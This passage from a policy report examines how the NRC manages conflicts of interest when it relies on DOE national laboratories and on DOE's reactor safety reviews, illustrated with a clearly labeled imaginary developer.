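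The wording gives the NRC broad discretion. If "cannot be mitigated" meant that nothing would help at all, the exception would hardly ever apply, because almost any conflict can be mitigated a little, for example by publishing the laboratory's assumptions so that others can criticize them. If it means that the available measures wouldn't help enough, the NRC has to decide how much is enough, and it may be under pressure to finish a review. The text also covers the operator of any DOE facility, which could literally include a commercial company that runs a cleanup site, even though the Senate committee was thinking of laboratories.

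The NRC's procedure is stricter than the law. The waiver rule in Management Directive 11.7 restores two conditions missing from the amendment, on whether the work is vital and whether other experts are available, and it still requires the executive director's approval. These limits are useful, but the NRC wrote them and could remove them without congressional approval.

Outsiders can't easily tell how the NRC has used its discretion. The Inspector General's 2010 audit counted three waivers in its sample of laboratory files, but that number doesn't show whether the NRC had controlled those conflicts or decided that it couldn't. For a private contractor, outsiders should be able to find this out from the papers in the Public Document Room. However, the regulation that requires those papers doesn't apply to agreements with other agencies, and the amendment has no such requirement. The law therefore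 requires the least explanation for the conflicts that the NRC is least able to control. Congress could fix this by making the NRC publish each decision, with any trade secrets removed.

### A center with few other clients

In October 1987 the NRC hired Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a nonprofit in San Antonio, Texas, to run a research center that would not work for the nuclear industry. SwRI set up the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, a federally funded research and development center. The government provides at least 70 percent of such a center's money under a long-term arrangement and gives it unusual access to official data and staff.

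The center's first job was to help the NRC review a permanent underground store for nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. DOE would be the applicant, so its laboratories were poorly placed to advise the regulator. In 1985 the NRC's staff expected the process to take 20 years or more. They wanted contractors who had no conflict with any party to the licensing hearings and would still be available at the end, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's audit of the center's contract (2023).

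The center's freedom from conflicts depends on its contract. Travers described agreements between the NRC and the center that cover outside work and assure the agency of "a very low potential" for conflicts. The center may still serve some other clients, such as the other federal agencies mentioned in an NRC (2018) notice, but its experts don't face the usual temptation to favor a company that might soon hire them.

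A charter also limits what the center can do for the NRC. Its mission is research and technical help on high-level waste, so in 1999 Travers thought that expanding it could help in at least two of the 28 technical areas. For other subjects, the NRC has relied on an exception that lets agencies award contracts without competition to preserve an essential research capability. Since 2014, a separate contract has covered such work when it matches the center's special skills. The work has included earthquake safety reviews after the Fukushima accident, studies of uranium sites and assessments of fire risk. Fire protection was one of the four areas in which the 1998 search found no substitute for the laboratories. Assessing fire risk differs from fire research, but the work suggests that an independent group can move into a related field with funding.

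### The cost of independence

The five-year contract that the NRC signed in 2012 was worth almost $76 million, or about $15 million a year, according to SwRI (2012). The next renewal, which SwRI (2018) announced in April 2018, was worth at most $52 million over five years, or about $10 million a year.

The center shrank because the NRC stopped work on the application for Yucca Mountain, the center's main subject. The NRC received its last money for Yucca Mountain in fiscal year 2011. The center turned to spent fuel storage, transport and other jobs. In October 2021, SwRI told the NRC that it had been running the center at a loss for several years. It put the losses at $600,000 for fiscal year 2021 and $1.5 million for 2022. SwRI and the NRC negotiated a reorganization and cost cuts over the next few months.

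The NRC also paid late. SwRI claimed that the agency owed it $599,414 for 89 jobs it had finished between 2011 and 2021. The NRC had asked SwRI to hold its final bills until someone was ready to process them, and on average the bills were more than three years late. The Inspector General's auditors pointed out that the money wouldn't have covered the losses. But the NRC treated the final bills as a low priority, even though a center that gives up other clients depends on the one it has.

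The commissioners voted in July 2022 to keep the center. In March 2023 the NRC renewed the contract for a seventh time, for one year, with four options that could extend it to March 2028. The work described in the NRC (2023) notice ranges from storing and transporting spent fuel to supporting research on advanced reactors and their fuel cycles. The auditors concluded that the NRC had met the federal requirements for the renewal, which include considering other sources and assessing the center's objectivity.

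Depending on one client can create its own bias. The center has little reason to please a reactor developer, but it may hesitate to tell the NRC that one of its earlier decisions was wrong. It could also feel pressure to agree if the agency were in a hurry to approve something. This seems less dangerous than depending on the industry, because the regulator's job is at least to find safety problems.

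The loss of expertise is a bigger problem. Experts who can't work for developers may not see a new fuel until the license application arrives, when the developer's partners have already studied it for years. Some knowledge also requires special facilities. The companies that failed the 1998 search on radiation damage had nowhere to test irradiated material, and $10 million a year would cover little of the cost of building and staffing such a facility.

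Yucca Mountain suited a dedicated center unusually well because it had one applicant, one site, and questions that seemed likely to stay much the same for decades. Even so, the work stopped early. A dedicated center would suit new reactors less well, because their developers use different fuels and coolants and some will never apply for a license. To have an independent expert ready for each design, the NRC would have to pay many specialists for years without knowing which of them it would need.

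A cheaper plan is to let a laboratory do the main work and keep a much smaller independent group to check it. The group's checks could satisfy the waiver's third condition, that the NRC be able to neutralize the conflict. The center may already do some of this checking. On May 29, 2026, the NRC ordered a $251,521 assessment of MACCS, a computer code that estimates the consequences of a reactor accident, according to Govly's *Delivery Order for MACCS Consequence Analysis by Southwest Research Institute* (2026). Sandia, a DOE laboratory, developed the code for the NRC.

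## How laboratories keep work for reactor developers apart from advice to the regulator

The NRC can screen a laboratory and attach conditions to its work, but it doesn't manage the laboratory. A developer's project and an NRC review may share equipment, a manager and the same few specialists. The laboratory's operator is responsible for keeping the two apart, under rules that DOE wrote.

Helping companies is part of the laboratories' job. In 1989, Congress made technology transfer, the passing of government research to industry, one of DOE's missions. Outside work also helps a laboratory keep skills and equipment that DOE's own projects might not fully use.

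### Five ways to use a laboratory

The simplest way for a developer to use a laboratory is to pay for the work through what the Department of Energy (DOE) calls a strategic partnership project. *Terms governing Strategic Partnership Projects*, part of DOE's purchasing rules, requires the customer to cover the full cost. DOE can add an administrative charge of up to 3 percent, according to its order *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), approved in August. The customer may also pay with federal money it received earlier, if the terms of that funding allow it, so a job that looks private may be partly funded by the government.

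The other routes divide the cost and the results differently.

| Route | Who pays | Who gets the results | What the laboratory gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid project | The company, in full | Usually the company, which can keep them confidential | Income that keeps specialists and equipment busy |
| Cooperative research agreement | Both contribute, but the laboratory can't give the company money | Each side can own its inventions, and the company can get an exclusive license to the laboratory's | Possible royalties |
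| GAIN voucher | DOE pays the laboratory, and the company covers at least 20 percent | Usually the same as in a cooperative agreement | DOE funding and a possible future customer |
| National Reactor Innovation Center | DOE funds the center, and companies mostly fund their own reactors | The company keeps its design, while rights to test data depend on the agreement | Users for its test sites |
| Cost-shared demonstration | DOE pays up to half and the company pays the rest | The company owns the design and the plant | Supporting work, and a success for a DOE program |

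GAIN, the Gateway for Accelerated Innovation in Nuclear, is a DOE program that began in 2016. Its projects last up to a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Trio of GAIN vouchers for sensors, materials, and fuels testing* (2025). A participating company can contribute its share of the cost in kind (GAIN, 2026). For a $400,000 project, DOE might pay the laboratory $320,000 and the company might contribute $80,000 worth of its engineers' time.

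In June 2026, GAIN chose a project in which Idaho National Laboratory will modify a risk-analysis program to help Aalo Atomics make design decisions. In another project from the same round, Oak Ridge will evaluate nuclear data for a small reactor that OrganiCore Nuclear is developing, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). GAIN vouchers also support work with established operators. In April, Nuclear Engineering International reported that Oak Ridge would study moisture in boiling water reactors with Constellation Energy, which already runs reactors under NRC licenses.

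Idaho National Laboratory also hosts the National Reactor Innovation Center, which helps companies test and demonstrate new designs. The center offers developers help "every step of the way," even if they build elsewhere, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Launching into tomorrow* (2026). Companies in its Launch Pad program also get priority access to DOE's process for authorizing reactors. The NRC can also use the center's computers and modeling codes, under an agreement that the Department of Energy (2019) announced.

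The biggest sums go to demonstration plants. In 2020 DOE chose TerraPower and X-energy to build one plant each and gave each company $80 million to start.

A laboratory rarely owns a share of a reactor it helps develop, so its stake in the design's success is mostly indirect. If the design succeeds, the laboratory may receive royalties and more testing work, and DOE has a reason to keep funding the program, whereas a failed design usually brings nothing further.

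Rights to the results affect safety as well as business. If a laboratory finds a weakness in a fuel during a paid project for a company, the company may own the finding, and the laboratory may have to keep it confidential. Applicants must give the NRC complete and accurate information, so a serious problem shouldn't stay hidden, but the company first decides which results are serious.

### Whom DOE's rules protect

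DOE has several safeguards of its own, though it designed few of them with the NRC in mind. *Organizational and consultant conflicts of interest*, part of its purchasing rules, requires a conflict clause in every contract to run a laboratory. DOE's contracting officer must also limit dealings between the laboratory's staff and the laboratory operator's parent company and affiliates. The limits cover access to the site, the transfer of technical information and any other advantage the parent might get from the contract. They mainly protect the parent's competitors, but they also help the NRC when it asks a laboratory about a reactor in which the operator's parent has an interest.

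A sentence in DOE's standard conflict clause, dated August 2009, could also protect the NRC directly. It bars a contractor from doing advisory work under the contract on another firm's product if the contractor has been substantially involved in developing that product. The NRC's *Additional Terms and Conditions for NRC Work* (2012) makes clear that laboratories do their NRC work under their operating contracts with DOE, so the clause, read literally, would stop a laboratory from reviewing a fuel model it had built for a developer.

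But DOE's contracting officer can lift that ban in writing, or waive the clause if that is in the government's best interests. The clause gives the NRC no say in either decision. Operating contracts need only include a "substantially similar" clause, so the wording may differ between laboratories.

DOE's approval of outside work does even less to protect the regulator from conflicts of interest. A laboratory may accept a company's project only if the work is expected to benefit the site's mission, does not harm DOE's programs there, and does not put the laboratory in direct competition with private firms. The last condition protects engineering companies that would struggle to compete with a government-built laboratory.

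A DOE official does not have to approve each project either. Under the August order, the contracting officer can approve a "master scope of work," a general description of the kinds of jobs a laboratory may take. The laboratory then decides whether each new job fits the description and sends DOE its decision in writing. This saves time on routine tests, but it lets a laboratory that wants the customer decide whether the job needs a closer look.

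On the same day, DOE approved a companion order for work that other federal agencies pay for, *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026). It requires DOE to certify that the work:

- fits the missions of DOE and the laboratory;
- won't harm DOE's programs at the site;
- won't put the laboratory in direct competition with private firms;
- won't become a burden on DOE's resources later.

Neither order includes a test of whether a company's project would compromise advice to a regulator. The second condition could work against the NRC. DOE presumably had staff and equipment in mind, but an NRC review that stopped a reactor DOE was paying to develop would also harm one of its programs. The 1974 Act should keep DOE from refusing the work for that reason, because it obliges other agencies to supply the research the NRC needs.

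The NRC's own safeguards are the ones that most clearly serve it. Its agreement with Sandia, *Technical Assistance in Support of Agency Programs* (2019), allowed up to $60.3 million of work over almost five years. Sandia had to make the NRC's usual disclosures with each proposal, for itself and its affiliates. But the disclosure form had no question about how Sandia would keep its work for reactor developers apart from its advice to the NRC.

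The 2012 terms help a little with that. The laboratory has to name the key people on an NRC project and get the agency's approval before replacing them. With those names, an NRC project manager can at least ask whether the same people work for the developer. Another term, which covers only personal conflicts, bars laboratory employees from evaluating the work of an organization that employs them or in which they have a significant financial interest.

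### What a wall between teams can stop

No national laboratory seems to have published a procedure for separating its NRC reviewers from colleagues who work for developers. Laboratories have written procedures for outside work in general, because a contract clause reproduced by FindLaw requires operators to draft them and submit them to DOE for approval. The closest public guidance on such separation comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and laboratories such as Sandia and Lawrence Livermore.

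The *NNSA Supplement to the DOE Acquisition Guide*, from about 2007, is guidance for contracting officers on handling conflicts of interest. NNSA was worried about these conflicts because groups of companies, some of them for-profit, had begun to win laboratory contracts. In one example, which is close to the NRC's situation, a laboratory oversees a contractor for another agency, and the contractor is an affiliate of one of the companies that run the laboratory. NNSA treats this as an actual conflict because the laboratory might be lenient with the affiliate.

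Federal rules require centers like the national laboratories to be objective and free of conflicts of interest, but NNSA warns its officers not to treat that requirement as evidence that the centers meet it. The NRC's chairman made roughly that assumption in 1979.

NNSA also describes firewalls, which isolate one part of an organization from another. A firewall can sometimes solve unequal access to information, for example by keeping one company's secrets from an affiliate that competes with it. But GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts, has consistently held that a firewall can't cure impaired objectivity. People on both sides of the firewall still know who employs them and who their employer's customers are.

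The guide also prohibits a contractor from avoiding its own conflict by handing the work to a subcontractor, because the subcontractor depends on the contractor for business. A laboratory that had helped a developer therefore couldn't make its review independent by hiring a consultant to write it.

NNSA's minimum standards for a contractor's conflict plan include a searchable list of clients, yearly training and a signed promise from each employee on the contract to report personal conflicts. A middle or upper manager with no conflict of their own must decide whether a conflict exists. A manager whose bonus depends on total sales, for instance, may be the wrong choice.

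### Testing a fuel and checking it

Accident-tolerant fuel is the best-documented case of laboratories working for both developers and the regulator on related questions. Fuel companies are developing materials that should last longer than today's if a reactor loses cooling, and they need NRC approval to sell them. DOE helps by testing the new fuels at its laboratories, whose facilities include two test reactors in Idaho and one at Oak Ridge.

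The NRC planned its work assuming it wouldn't have to run its own confirmatory tests of particular designs, according to *Interactions with US Department of Energy*, which it last updated in June 2024. Applicants, DOE and others would supply the data. The NRC would check the companies' claims with computer codes, including one that Oak Ridge maintains and another that Sandia developed.

Oak Ridge was thus helping to produce evidence about the fuels while maintaining a tool the NRC would use to judge them. The arrangement is efficient, and nothing in the NRC's account suggests that anyone at Oak Ridge distorted a result. The more likely danger is a shared error. If the instruments in a test reactor read slightly low, the error could affect both a company's application and the NRC's check, and the two would agree even though both were wrong.

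The NRC had some protection because its staff visited the test facilities and kept track of the test plans. The agency could also order its own tests if the data proved inadequate, though that would delay approval. The NRC's account doesn't describe which teams did what at Oak Ridge or who managed them, so readers can't tell from it whether separate teams would have been enough. This section uses an invented case instead.

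### A review behind a wall

Suppose that in January 2027 the NRC asks a laboratory to review a new fuel from Larch Energy, an imaginary developer. The laboratory has 12 fuel specialists. Five of them built Larch's computer model of the fuel, finishing in early 2023. Three others are testing samples of the fuel under a $3 million Larch-funded contract. The review for the NRC is worth $400,000.

The laboratory first has to find the conflict. A search that met only NNSA's minimum standard would go back 36 months, so it would identify the three testers but miss the five modelers. The NRC normally asks about five years of past work, which would cover both groups.

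That leaves four people. Two of them report to the group leader who approved the Larch model, so the laboratory puts all four under a manager from another division. They keep their files in a separate system and receive Larch's documents through the NRC. They may not discuss the review with the other eight.

Equipment is harder to divide because the laboratory has a single hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material, where the same technicians work for every customer. The laboratory can give the NRC's samples code numbers so that the technicians don't know whose they are, and let an NRC engineer watch the measurements.

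These steps would help a lot. The people who built the model would no longer judge it, and Larch would be less likely to hear about the NRC's doubts in advance. The four reviewers might still hesitate to embarrass colleagues they have known for years, but that is a milder problem than having people check their own work.

The wall could also keep the NRC from learning something it needs to know. Suppose the testers have noticed that two of 20 samples swelled more than the model predicts. Reviewers who might otherwise have heard about this informally now depend on Larch to report it. The NRC should therefore ask Larch for all its test results before the review begins, including those the company considers unrepresentative.

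The wall would also have no effect on the $3 million. The laboratory's director would know that Larch was paying more than seven times as much as the NRC and might order a larger round of tests next year. The director could help Larch without telling the reviewers to be lenient, either by giving the best staff to the Larch project or by questioning whether the review needed another month.

### The managers above the wall

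If the laboratory were a private firm, the NRC would treat all its teams as one contractor, regardless of division, and would normally refuse to hire it. Unlike private firms, laboratories do outside work at cost, so their managers don't share in profits as a consulting firm's partners might. But laboratories still need the income to keep their specialists, and DOE's August order requires its field offices to set performance goals for work with companies.

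Laboratory managers can also have opinions about how the NRC should do its job. In April 2025 three leaders at Idaho National Laboratory, including its director, John Wagner, published *Recommendations to Improve Nuclear Licensing* (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin 2025). It proposed limiting reviews by the NRC's independent committee of safety experts, letting NRC staff meet applicants in private, and giving the agency three months to decide on very small reactors whose designs it had already approved. It also proposed letting DOE authorize commercial reactors on federal land. E&E News' *DOE-led nuclear licensing gains traction under Trump* described the laboratory as volunteering to help DOE do that job in the NRC's place.

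A House committee had asked the laboratory's operator for suggestions, some of which may be good. Burdick and colleagues also wrote that the country benefits from robust oversight by both agencies. They described the operator as a long-term partner of the government with "a level of independence" suited to judging such questions, and said its views drew on discussions with regulators, developers and licensees.

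A scientist in Idaho who tells the regulator that a new fuel needs another year of tests would be working for an organization whose leaders have publicly campaigned for faster licensing. Having a separate team advise the regulator wouldn't change that. Separation is probably enough when the work for the developer was small and ended some time ago, because the main risk then is that people will defend what they built, but it isn't enough when the developer is still a big customer or the laboratory's leaders have tied their reputation to the design.

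### Scarce people and shared machines

Laboratory managers can fairly argue that complete separation is impossible because some facilities have to be shared. The NRC's agreement with Sandia lists more than a dozen special facilities, including a research reactor and a sealed vessel for studying steam explosions and burning liquid metal. Building a second set solely for the regulator's experiments would be impractical.

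The specialists are as hard to duplicate as the machines. Under the same agreement, the NRC wanted people with at least ten years of direct nuclear power experience in their discipline. Almost anyone who meets that requirement has worked for the industry, DOE or the NRC itself. Wagner, for example, told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee that he started at a company that designed and licensed spent fuel storage systems. He then spent 17 years at Oak Ridge, where he supported both DOE and the NRC on storage, transport and disposal. The NRC would have gained little by turning down someone with that background, and a rule strict enough to do so would exclude most of his field.

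The reply is strong for equipment, since a test reactor gives the same readings whoever pays for the time. It is reasonable for specialists too, provided they don't review their own work. It is much weaker for managers, because a laboratory with thousands of employees can surely find one senior person who has no developer projects to win, and let that person choose the NRC's reviewers, set their deadlines and judge their performance. This would cost little and would protect the reviewers from at least some of the pressure to please a customer. The NRC could ask for that person's name on the disclosure form it already uses.

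## How far the NRC relies on safety reviews by the Department of Energy

The safeguards described so far apply when the NRC orders advice from a laboratory or firm. Since 2025 the agency has also been preparing to build on safety reviews it didn't order, which DOE conducts when it authorizes a new reactor itself. A developer that later wants a commercial license can use DOE's conclusions in its application. Section 170A probably doesn't cover documents that applicants submit, so the NRC could receive DOE's conclusions without checking them for conflicts of interest.

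### An agreement to share expertise

On October 7, 2019, the NRC and the Department of Energy (DOE) signed a memorandum of understanding on sharing technical expertise and computing resources. DOE said the memorandum would center on the National Reactor Innovation Center, which the Nuclear Energy Innovation Capabilities Act of 2017 had authorized. The memorandum doesn't change who regulates what, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors. The NRC licenses commercial reactors, and DOE can authorize reactors for government use or demonstration.

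The agencies have since supplemented their memorandum with a series of addenda. The *Addendum to DOE/NRC Memorandum of Understanding on Nuclear Energy Innovation* dates from April 2020, when DOE was planning the program that later funded TerraPower and X-energy. DOE wanted the NRC's comments on its call for proposals so that companies would supply the information they would later need for a license. The NRC agreed to answer general questions, but not to review individual proposals, recommend designs or help choose the winners. DOE promised to phrase its requests "in a generic sense so as not to compromise NRC independence."

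These limits protected the NRC from its own conflict of interest, because a regulator that had helped pick a design would find it awkward to refuse that design a license.

DOE and NRC's *Addendum No. 2 to the Memorandum of Understanding*, signed in February 2021, applied similar limits to the NRC's dealings with the innovation center. DOE and NRC's *Addendum No. 5 to the Memorandum of Understanding* did the same in 2022 for research on new fuels, but also let the agencies run joint projects and share the cost. In 2023, DOE and NRC's *Addendum No. 7 to the Memorandum of Understanding* put the NRC in charge of environmental reviews for reactors that DOE supports. DOE may draft parts of those reviews and send experts to testify at NRC hearings, but the NRC makes the final findings on licensing.

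| Addendum | Subject | The NRC's distance from DOE's decisions | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addendum 1 (2020) | Call for demonstration projects | No design recommendations, no part in selection | The agencies will resolve them together |
| Addendum 2 (2021) | National Reactor Innovation Center | Same | Same promise, citing section 170A |
| Addendum 5 (2022) | Research on new fuels | Same | Same promise, citing section 170A |
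| Addendum 7 (2023) | Environmental reviews | Each agency makes its own decisions | Same promise, plus an argument that DOE has no financial stake |
| Addendum 9 (2025) | Reactors that DOE authorizes | NRC staff may work on DOE's reviews | No separate section |

Addendum 7 argues that DOE won't hold the licenses, buy the power or gain from its sale, and so "experiences no financial impacts if the project succeeds or fails." Even if that is true, DOE may have other reasons to want the project to succeed, because the same addendum describes it as responsible for promoting the development of nuclear power.

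The section missing from Addendum 9 matters less than the change in the NRC's role. The agencies agreed to follow all applicable laws, which include section 170A, and stated that the NRC's independence was unchanged. The earlier clauses were also weak, since they committed the agencies only to work together on any conflict that arose. Under the early addenda, the NRC stayed out of DOE's decisions about particular designs, but its staff can now help DOE make them. DOE still chooses the companies without the NRC, but deciding whether a design is safe is much closer to the decision the NRC will have to make later.

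### From a DOE review to an NRC license

The change began on May 23, 2025, when the president signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One, on reactor testing at DOE, led to the pilot program that took on 11 projects that August. Another required the NRC to create a faster route for designs that DOE or the Defense Department (now called the Department of War) had tested and found to work safely. The NRC and DOE signed Addendum 9 on October 24 and posted it on November 3, according to Nuclear News' *NRC, DOE update MOU* (2025).

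The example of Larch Energy, the imaginary fuel developer, shows how DOE and NRC's *Addendum No. 9 to the Memorandum of Understanding* works. Larch has designed a small reactor and joined the pilot program. It pays for its own test reactor but needs DOE's authorization to run it, so it writes a documented safety analysis, which describes what could go wrong and how the design would prevent or limit the harm. DOE plans and carries out the review of this analysis, then decides whether to approve the reactor.

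DOE can ask the NRC to lend it engineers for the review. DOE trains them in its own methods and later tells the NRC how well they performed. If the engineers raise a technical concern that can't be settled in the review, they have to use a DOE office's procedure for professional disagreements.

Other NRC staff may watch on a "not-to-interfere basis." Under the addendum, they observe only to learn about DOE's process and the technology, and to spot subjects that DOE's review may not cover. Camacho (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* that NRC guidance signed in December 2025 also lets staff ask questions and submit input. This is useful because an early question from the NRC could improve a design before Larch builds it, although DOE still makes the decision.

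After testing the reactor, Larch applies to the NRC for a license to sell power from a commercial version. DOE gives the NRC the documents from its review. The NRC then concentrates on new risks, such as those from changes to the design, "rather than revisiting risks that have already been addressed in the DOE review."

How much of DOE's safety review the NRC can reopen depends on the wording of the executive order and Addendum 9. By the NRC's account, the order calls for its review to focus "solely" on risks from the new application. Addendum 9 leaves out "solely" and refers to safety issues that the NRC identifies during its own licensing review, which may arise from design changes "among other things." An NRC engineer who found an old mistake in DOE's review could therefore probably pursue it. *US Agencies Expand Cooperation to Accelerate Advanced Nuclear Development*, by the law firm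 Morgan Lewis, traces the addendum's language directly to the order. That is broadly right but omits this difference.

Addendum 9 leaves the NRC responsible for demonstration reactors meant to show a design's commercial use. Larch is presumably building its test reactor because it hopes to sell the design, so whether the NRC or DOE should review the first reactor may depend on how Larch and DOE describe its purpose.

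### DOE on several sides of one review

By the time Larch applies for its commercial license, DOE could have had six roles in the project:

- It chose Larch for a program meant to get reactors running quickly.
- It helped Larch understand the regulations.
- It owns the laboratory that tested Larch's fuel.
- It reviewed Larch's safety analysis and authorized the test reactor.
- It assessed the work of the NRC engineers who took part.
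- It owns the laboratories that the NRC would normally ask for a second opinion.

Many organizations have two of these roles without much trouble, such as a test site that also offers advice on regulations. But DOE has all six, which gives it a reason to want a favorable answer, a large part in producing it and some influence over the people who might challenge it. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position before 1974, but unlike DOE, it could also license commercial reactors.

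The NRC engineers on loan to DOE are also in a difficult position. Host organizations commonly comment on the performance of borrowed staff, and these engineers may comment on DOE's process in return. But an engineer who delayed a review shortly before a presidential deadline might reasonably worry about what DOE would tell the NRC about their work.

Addendum 9 also has no rule on what those engineers do when they return to the NRC. They would know more about Larch's reactor than anyone else there, so they would be an obvious choice to review its license application. They would then be deciding whether to reopen conclusions they had helped to reach. The NRC could avoid this conflict and still use their knowledge by having them brief the new reviewers and letting someone else make the decisions.

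It is also harder for the NRC to learn about a national laboratory's work for Larch when DOE orders the safety review. If the NRC ordered a review of Larch's fuel model, the laboratory would have to disclose that it had built the model. If DOE used the same people to review the model for its own authorization, any duty to disclose that work would be to DOE. The NRC could still ask for the disclosure, and Addendum 9 commits DOE to share the information that the NRC needs for later licensing. But the addendum does not require DOE to list the reviewers' other clients.

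### What a test reactor can prove

One argument for relying on DOE's reviews is that it avoids duplication. If DOE has already checked how a reactor behaves when a pump fails, repeating the work takes time and money that NRC engineers could spend on something nobody has examined. In its April proposal for the faster route, the NRC (2026) expected to avoid repeating DOE's reviews wherever they covered the same issues as its own. It expected savings for applicants and for itself but couldn't usefully estimate them.

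Test data are a better reason for the NRC to rely on the Department of Energy's work. Much of the evidence for a new design comes from computer models, because nobody has run the reactor. Measurements from a working reactor can show that a model is wrong, even if everyone who built and reviewed it made the same mistake. The Department calls the pilot program's data "invaluable" for companies that later want NRC licenses.

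Four of the program's reactors have reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. The first was Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 at Idaho National Laboratory (DOE, *Department of Energy Celebrates First Advanced Reactor Criticality*). The third was Deployable Energy's Unity, at the same laboratory (Patel, 2026, *Deployable Energy’s Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL*). Aalo Atomics' reactor, also there, became the fourth on July 4, the president's target date (Patel, 2026, *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*). So at least three of the four ran at a laboratory whose leaders had called for faster licensing a month before the executive orders.

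Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas followed in August. DOE had lifted its last restriction on running the reactor by November 12, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026).

At least seven of the original 11 projects missed the July date. One was Deep Fission's plan to run a reactor at the bottom of a mile-deep hole in Kansas. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reported DOE's approval of its safety design only on August 6. The missed dates are mildly reassuring, because it would be more worrying if DOE had approved everything in time for the deadline, but the companies themselves may have been late.

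The Antares and Aalo demonstrations reached criticality at "zero power," meaning that the reactors sustained a chain reaction while producing almost no heat. Such a test shows whether physicists have correctly predicted the core's nuclear behavior, but it reveals little about how hot the fuel gets at full power or what happens if the coolant escapes. The faster route is for designs that have "demonstrated the ability to function safely," and the NRC will have to decide how much operation, and at what power, meets that standard.

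The NRC also needs to distinguish DOE's measurements from its conclusions. If Larch's instruments were accurate and the company hands over all the readings, a temperature reading is equally useful no matter who wanted the reactor to succeed. DOE's finding that the fuel has an adequate safety margin is a judgment made by people who had a deadline. The NRC could safely accept many of the measurements while checking the most important judgments itself. Its new rule covers both measurements and judgments.

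### The rule that carries it out

On April 2, 2026, the NRC proposed its rule to streamline licensing. "We're going to build on that work, not repeat it," said Jeremy Bowen, the head of its new advanced reactor office, in an NRC release. After receiving 136 comment submissions, the agency announced the final version on October 22, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule takes effect 30 days after its publication in the Federal Register.

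Even with DOE's approval, a company that wants to sell electricity from its reactor needs an NRC license under the Atomic Energy Act, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026). Under the final rule, the company can cite DOE's authorization as evidence that its safety features work, but it must show how that authorization satisfies the NRC's requirements. It must also address any differences in design, site, hazards or the assumptions behind the safety case.

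The NRC made the final rule a little more cautious than the proposal. The April proposal listed DOE's authorization and successful testing as a third way to show that a new design works, alongside the two already in NRC regulations. The final rule in October moved this option to a separate paragraph and added that applicants who use it must still meet the original requirement. The NRC also changed how it described the executive order. In April it wrote that the order "requires" a faster route and that the NRC's review "shall" focus solely on new risks. In October it wrote that the order "contemplates" the route and that the review "should" focus on those risks. The new wording may only be tidier drafting, but it suggests that the NRC wants room to look at old risks too.

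The NRC will need room to re-examine what DOE has approved. Suppose DOE accepted Larch's assumption that a coating on the fuel stays intact up to a certain temperature, but the true limit is 100 degrees lower. Larch uses the same coating and the same assumption in its commercial reactor. Its list of differences from the design DOE reviewed will be complete and honest, but it won't include the mistake because neither the coating nor the assumption has changed. An NRC reviewer could catch the mistake only by checking the assumption again, even though DOE had already approved it.

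On November 23 the NRC published guidance on using the new route (Headwaters Wire, *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized*, 2026). The guidance sets out NRC requirements in some basic areas of reactor safety, so that developers can try to meet them while DOE is still reviewing the design. This is probably the most useful part of the arrangement. If Larch knew in advance which tests the NRC would want, it could run them on the pilot reactor instead of learning years later that they were missing. But the guidance is voluntary and doesn't cover every requirement.

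### Objections from scientists and former regulators

Soon after the agencies posted Addendum 9, Camacho (2025) reported in *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* that some scientists and former regulators warned the plan could endanger the public. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the plan put the NRC in "a subservient position" to DOE and called it "a hollowing out" of independent regulation.

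The NRC replies that it still makes the licensing decision under its own standards. "This is not a shortcut, this is not a compromise," its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters in October, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026). He added that the NRC might be stricter than DOE on the effects of severe accidents outside the plant and on natural hazards such as earthquakes.

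Nieh is right about the NRC's legal powers, but Lyman is concerned about how the agency will use them. The president also ordered the NRC to finish its decisions on new designs within 18 months, and a reviewer short of time has a strong reason to accept whatever DOE has already reviewed. Nieh's examples don't fully answer this concern, because they mostly involve things that would differ at a commercial site, while a mistake in the reactor's basic design would be present at both sites.

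Lyman also argued that, for all its flaws, the NRC's process is "far more rigorous and transparent" than DOE's. The rule partly addresses rigor by making applicants tie DOE's results to NRC requirements, provided that NRC staff test those links. It does less to address transparency. Under Addendum 9, companies' commercial data from the projects can qualify for up to 30 years of protection from public disclosure. There are good reasons to protect trade secrets, and the NRC can see the data. But the conflicts at Science Applications and its successor came to light in open proceedings, and a less open review would probably miss more such conflicts.

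In *Comments by Beyond Nuclear, Inc., Nuclear Information and Resource Service* (2026), 13 organizations argued that the rule, then still a proposal, changed the standard for approving reactors and violated several laws, including the 1974 Act that separated promotion from regulation. They wrote that an executive order couldn't excuse the NRC from following those laws. They also adopted comments from the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia on a related DOE notice about exempting advanced reactors from detailed environmental review.

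Beyond Nuclear campaigns to phase out nuclear power and might well oppose any faster route, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The groups overstated some of it by complaining that the NRC had explained its changes in a single paragraph, when the proposal discussed them at greater length. But the proposal did not compare DOE's safety reviews with the NRC's or explain why DOE's deserved so much trust.

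The NRC based the final rule on its powers under the Atomic Energy Act to write regulations and decide what information applicants must supply. It also said that applicants remain responsible for meeting every legal requirement. That seems a fairly strong defense of the rule itself, because letting a company submit more evidence doesn't lower the standard the evidence must meet. The groups would have a better case against a particular license if the NRC had accepted a DOE conclusion on an important safety question without examining it.

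The rule was only weeks old in early December 2026, and the NRC had not yet finished a license review by which to judge it. For the first few reviews, the NRC could publish a list of the DOE conclusions it accepted, marking the ones it had checked independently. It could also have engineers who took no part in DOE's review repeat a few of the most important calculations. If they kept getting the same answers as DOE, the NRC would have a good reason to rely more on DOE's reviews.

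## Checks on the technical advice itself

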